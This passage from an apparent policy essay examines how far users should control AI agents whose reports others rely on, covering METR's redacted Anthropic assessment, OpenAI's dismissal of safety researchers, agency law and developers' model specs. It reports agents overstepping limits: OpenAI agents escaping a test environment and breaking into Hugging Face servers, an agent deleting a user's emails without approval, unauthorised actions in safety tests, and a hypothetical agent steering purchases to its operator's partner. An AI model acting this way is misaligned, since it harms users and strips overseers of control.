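Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that rival developers could use to speed up their own work.

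Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions as a condition of getting it, though he would have preferred fewer. But the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important that somebody else looks at it.

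The risk of helping competitors is a good reason to withhold evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a second assessor who has promised to keep it secret. That assessor could examine a sample of the redacted material and publish one sentence on whether it supports METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Either check would be closer to the colleges' visits in Gujarat than anything in the current arrangement.

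METR took no payment, but it needed access, and Anthropic decides whether to grant it again. Stock analysts similarly depended on the managers of the companies they covered for access. So far, METR has criticised Anthropic anyway. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

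That review also shows why access matters. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic did think privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a correction nobody could have made without the private report.

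Bot Mutiny also mentions that Anthropic gave METR free use of AI models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. If these were Claude models, METR relied on the company it was assessing for part of its judgement as well as for evidence. A cautious assessor could repeat the main calculations with another developer's model at little cost.

### OpenAI and its dismissed researchers

An assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk, and the company being assessed can fire those employees. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

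In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

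The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter says that Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

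Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company needs some control over its secrets, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while talking to an assessor in good faith. But OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and decided on the punishment, and by Korbak's account the dispute concerned an outside assessor of OpenAI. Even if OpenAI did all three fairly, a cautious employee might decide it is safer to tell the next assessor less.

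As a partial remedy, the bank rules prohibited firms from retaliating against analysts for unfavourable research on a client. A similar rule for outside assessments would have to protect the people who supply the evidence. Before the work begins, the developer and the assessor could agree in writing on what staff may share. They could also name a third party to judge any alleged breach before the developer dismisses anyone over it.

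The acquisition needs this protection too. Suppose a junior member of the finance team tells the board's agent that her boss raised the growth forecast the night before the meeting. The finance chief could punish her for speaking up, even if the directors chose the agent carefully.

### Who could punish a user

All of these arrangements need someone who can impose a penalty. Gujarat's regulator could withdraw an auditor's certification or have a factory's electricity cut off. FINRA can fine a brokerage, and bias fell most at the banks that regulators had already punished. But no regulator licenses most users of AI agents, so a finance chief who secretly rehearses on another account does not risk losing a licence.

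Her employer can still punish her, and cheap checking makes this more practical. Suppose she gets her $600,000 bonus only if she slants the report, and an honest report would earn her nothing. If the company catches her with probability q, it takes back the bonus and imposes a further penalty F. Slanting the report doesn't pay if

(1 − q) × $600,000 < q × F

so the penalty has to be larger than $600,000 × (1 − q) / q.

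| Chance of catching her | Further penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | $2.4 million |
| 50% | $600,000 |
| 80% | $150,000 |

A company would struggle to collect $2.4 million from an employee, but losing a well-paid job probably costs a finance chief more than $150,000. The company should put both consequences in her contract before the deal begins. It would have to be willing to enforce them, which is doubtful if the purchase has gone ahead and the chief executive is pleased with it.

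The agent's developer could close the deployer's account, but it would lose a paying customer, and it usually can't see how the deployer presents the agent's report. An outside party that relies on the report has better options if it has bargaining power. For example, a bank that lends money based on an agent's valuation can write a loan agreement that requires the borrower to disclose every run of the agent and lets the bank demand early repayment if the borrower makes a false statement.

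Readers who have no contract have the least protection when they rely on an agent's conclusions. Someone who doesn't work for a brokerage could have an agent write fifty reports on a share he owns, then post only the most enthusiastic one online. FINRA's research rules cover brokerages, so they wouldn't apply to him. Anti-fraud law might, but a prosecutor would first have to learn that the other forty-nine reports existed.

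## When should the user's control prevail over the agent's independence?

Any limit on the finance chief's power over the agent also limits her power to fix its mistakes. She probably knows the rival's business better than the lawyer or the directors do, so she will sometimes be right when the agent is wrong. Agency law also favours control, because it requires people who act for someone else to be loyal to that person and follow their instructions.

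### Mistakes that the user can catch

Someone has to be able to stop an agent that acts without authorisation. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a security researcher at Meta whose agent deleted e-mails from her inbox in February 2026, although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. They also cite a report from the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases.

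An agent that only writes reports can still be confidently wrong. Suppose it values the rival at ten times its yearly profit of $40 million, or $400 million. The finance chief knows that the rival has just agreed a contract that isn't in the files and will add $4 million a year in profit. Her correction raises the valuation to $440 million. If a firewall kept her out completely, the board might reject a good deal because a document was missing.

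Shutting out the user doesn't make an agent neutral either. The agent still has prior beliefs, for instance about an industry, and if those beliefs distorted the result, a user who noticed could not correct it.

### What agency law expects

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, quote the standard American definition of agency as a fiduciary relationship in which an agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Instructions can't cover everything, so the agent also has implied authority to do what the task reasonably seems to need. If the principal asks her agent to send a document by overnight mail for up to $100, the agent can choose the carrier. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50.

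The duty of loyalty covers much of what an agent's instructions leave out. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent who is sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference, even if nobody told him not to.

These rules don't transfer directly to software, which can't agree to obey anyone and has no money to pay the $50. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, therefore treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look for engineering solutions. For example, the interfaces that connect an agent to a shop's systems can limit what the agent can do. Explaining an agent's actions both before and after it acts can help users prevent or reverse mistakes. Desai and Riedl find that computer scientists have given little attention to loyalty and conflicts of interest, and want developers to address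 both in training.

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts will impose a duty of loyalty on developers without new legislation. Under existing law, an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, and a user has no such control over the developer. They want Congress to create the duty and limit it to the tasks that users delegate.

### Shadow principals

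User control also offers some protection against other people's influence. Stocker and Lehr's "shadow principals" included developers, platforms and advertisers. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, uses the term for developers and describes their influence over an agent as persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete. She argues that agency law can't yet deal with a party that shapes an agent's behaviour while the agent supposedly acts for someone else, and she would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

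In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 but pays the higher price, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's budget, so she may never learn that she overpaid by $25. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

An advertiser could gain the same kind of influence. Amazon's shopping agent recommends products and can buy them, and Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that Amazon has a reason to steer customers towards its advertising partners. They report that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs these interests, but they don't show that Amazon steers customers this way. A draft bill by Senator Mark Warner would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense.

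If the finance chief can't steer the agent, its conclusions depend more on what its developer trained it to do. If she could steer it, she could ask it to list every option it rejected, or compare its answer with one from another developer's model. But the lawyer or a committee of directors could do the same. Shadow principals are a good reason for somebody at the company to control the agent, but it doesn't have to be the finance chief, whose bonus is at stake.

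### Lawyers and auditors

Loyalty to the finance chief conflicts with honesty towards the board when she wants a one-sided report and the directors expect a balanced one. But as an officer of the company, she is legally an agent too and owes it loyalty. If she slants a report to earn her bonus, she is in much the same position as the buyer who pockets $1,000 on the widgets. An AI agent that helps her puts loyalty to her ahead of the interests of the company they both work for. The AI agent sees only her instructions, though, and usually can't tell whether the company would approve of them.

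Human professions reduce this problem by settling in advance whose side someone is on. A lawyer argues the client's case and emphasises the facts that help it. US lawyers may not knowingly tell a court something false, but they don't have to make the other side's argument. This rarely misleads judges, because they know that lawyers represent their clients and they usually hear from the other side's lawyer too.

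A company also pays its auditor, but investors and lenders rely on the auditor's opinion. In a 1984 case involving the accounting firm Arthur Young, the US Supreme Court contrasted the lawyer's role as a confidential adviser and advocate with the auditor's role as a "public watchdog". The court said this role requires the auditor to be independent of the client. An auditor therefore may not act as the client's advocate.

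Clients still have a lot of control over their auditors. A company can point out factual errors, refuse to change its accounts or dismiss the auditor. But it can't dictate the auditor's opinion, and a listed US company has to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements over the accounts.

OpenAI has used a third comparison, to a consultant working for a client. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it added a principle in September 2025 that an agent, like such a consultant, should act only within a scope agreed with the user. The comparison fits the acquisition well. It also shows the problem, because a consultant may be arguing for a decision the client has already made or giving a second opinion on it, and a reader can't always tell which from the report. The finance chief can have an AI agent do both jobs in one afternoon.

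### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use good judgement where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the order in which a model should obey people has hardly changed. OpenAI (2025) had set out that order in detail a year earlier. The table applies this order to the acquisition, from the highest authority to the lowest.

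| Level of authority | In the acquisition |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec, which nobody can override in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI's other instructions |
| Developer | Standing instructions from whoever set up the agent, perhaps the company's IT staff |
| User | The finance chief's requests |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context alone can override |
| No authority | Documents the agent reads, including a memo from the board |

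By default, an agent should not treat a memo from the directors as an instruction if the finance chief just includes it in the files. If the IT staff put the same memo in the standing instructions, it would take priority over her instructions. A board that wants the agent to report all the unfavourable evidence should put that requirement in the standing instructions and make sure she can't edit them.

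The 2025 version also acknowledged that a model built into another company's software can't determine how its output relates to what the final user sees. Predicting what a director will read a week later is even harder for a model.

The current Spec still leaves decisions to people. In a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model that expects the user to regret a decision can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but should not act as if the user had already changed their mind. Mowshowitz adds that models must support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and should say when they disagree with a decision.

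According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should, under the Spec, be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are unsure of. On harm to others, they should consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, attend to the circumstances of the people affected and follow relevant professional norms. Those norms might protect the board, since a valuer shouldn't adjust a price to suit whoever commissioned the work. But an advocate may argue for one side, so the outcome depends on whether the model treats its job as valuation or advocacy.

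A new part of the Spec could make slanted reports more likely. OpenAI wants models to use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. A good assistant does this, but Zhao and colleagues found that models answered financial questions less accurately when they had notes about a user's preferences. The model has to use the notes to work out what the finance chief wants it to do, without letting what she hopes is true influence its conclusions.

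Anthropic's constitution gives users similar freedom. It instructs Claude to treat them as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", The Decoder reports. But it is more explicit about people outside the conversation. The version published in January 2026 classifies creating false impressions through selective framing as deception, and its standards for a good professional include not deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

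This gives the directors more protection on paper than OpenAI's general language about care, but the difference may be small in practice because neither company's model can stop the finance chief from changing a report's title afterwards.

### A possible dividing line

One way to reconcile control with independence is to let users stop, correct and overrule the agent as they like, but forbid them to tell others that a conclusion is independent if they have altered or selected it. This duty would fall on the user because the agent can't see what happens to its report.

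Private advice is the easiest case. An owner who is spending her own money can tell the agent to assume 10% growth, run it twenty times and ignore the results. Nobody else relies on the answer, so she doesn't have to disclose any of this. If she later sends her favourite valuation to a bank to support a loan application, she would have to tell the bank about the growth assumption and the other nineteen runs.

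Advocacy is also acceptable if the reader knows it is advocacy. The finance chief may give the board a one-sided case for the deal under her own name, titled "Why we should buy". Anthropic calls such writing "performative assertions", and Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* gives playing devil's advocate as an example. The finance chief may not retitle the same pages "Independent AI assessment", because that would present advocacy as an independent conclusion.

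When the report is for the board, she may still overrule the agent. Suppose the agent values the rival at $340 million, but she thinks $400 million is right because the agent has underestimated the savings from a merger. She can recommend $400 million, provided the directors also see the original figure and her reasons for changing it. She can stop the agent halfway through, provided the directors learn that she did. She can cut a forty-page report to five pages, but she should attach the original because the pages she cut may contain warnings.

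The line's weakest point is its assumption that the agent had a conclusion of its own before the user altered it. The finance chief chose the question, the model and much of the evidence, so even the first draft partly reflects her judgement. The same change can also both correct an error and steer the result.

Suppose that, in the missing contract example, $6 million of the rival's $40 million profit came from the one-time sale of a building. The finance chief knows this too but doesn't mention it.

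| What the agent knows | Yearly profit it uses | Valuation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | $40 million | $400 million | $20 million too high |
| Only the contract | $44 million | $440 million | $60 million too high |
| Both facts | $38 million | $380 million | None |

Her one correction was true, but it tripled the error. Even if she disclosed it in full, attached the original report and showed that she ran the agent only once, the directors still wouldn't know about the building.

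It seems better for an executive to make claims that are narrower than "independent" and that someone can check, such as "the agent's first valuation was $400 million, and I added one contract". If a stricter rule denied the word "independent" to any report that an interested person had influenced, nearly every report that an executive commissions would fail, and directors would soon learn to ignore the label's absence.

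Such claims would expose rewritten conclusions and, where the company records every run, conclusions picked from among several runs. They don't expose facts that she leaves out, so someone without a stake also has to look for errors in the other direction. For a $400 million purchase, she should probably have to send her corrections through that person. If she is choosing an office laptop supplier and has nothing to gain from the choice, she can correct the agent herself and note what she changed.
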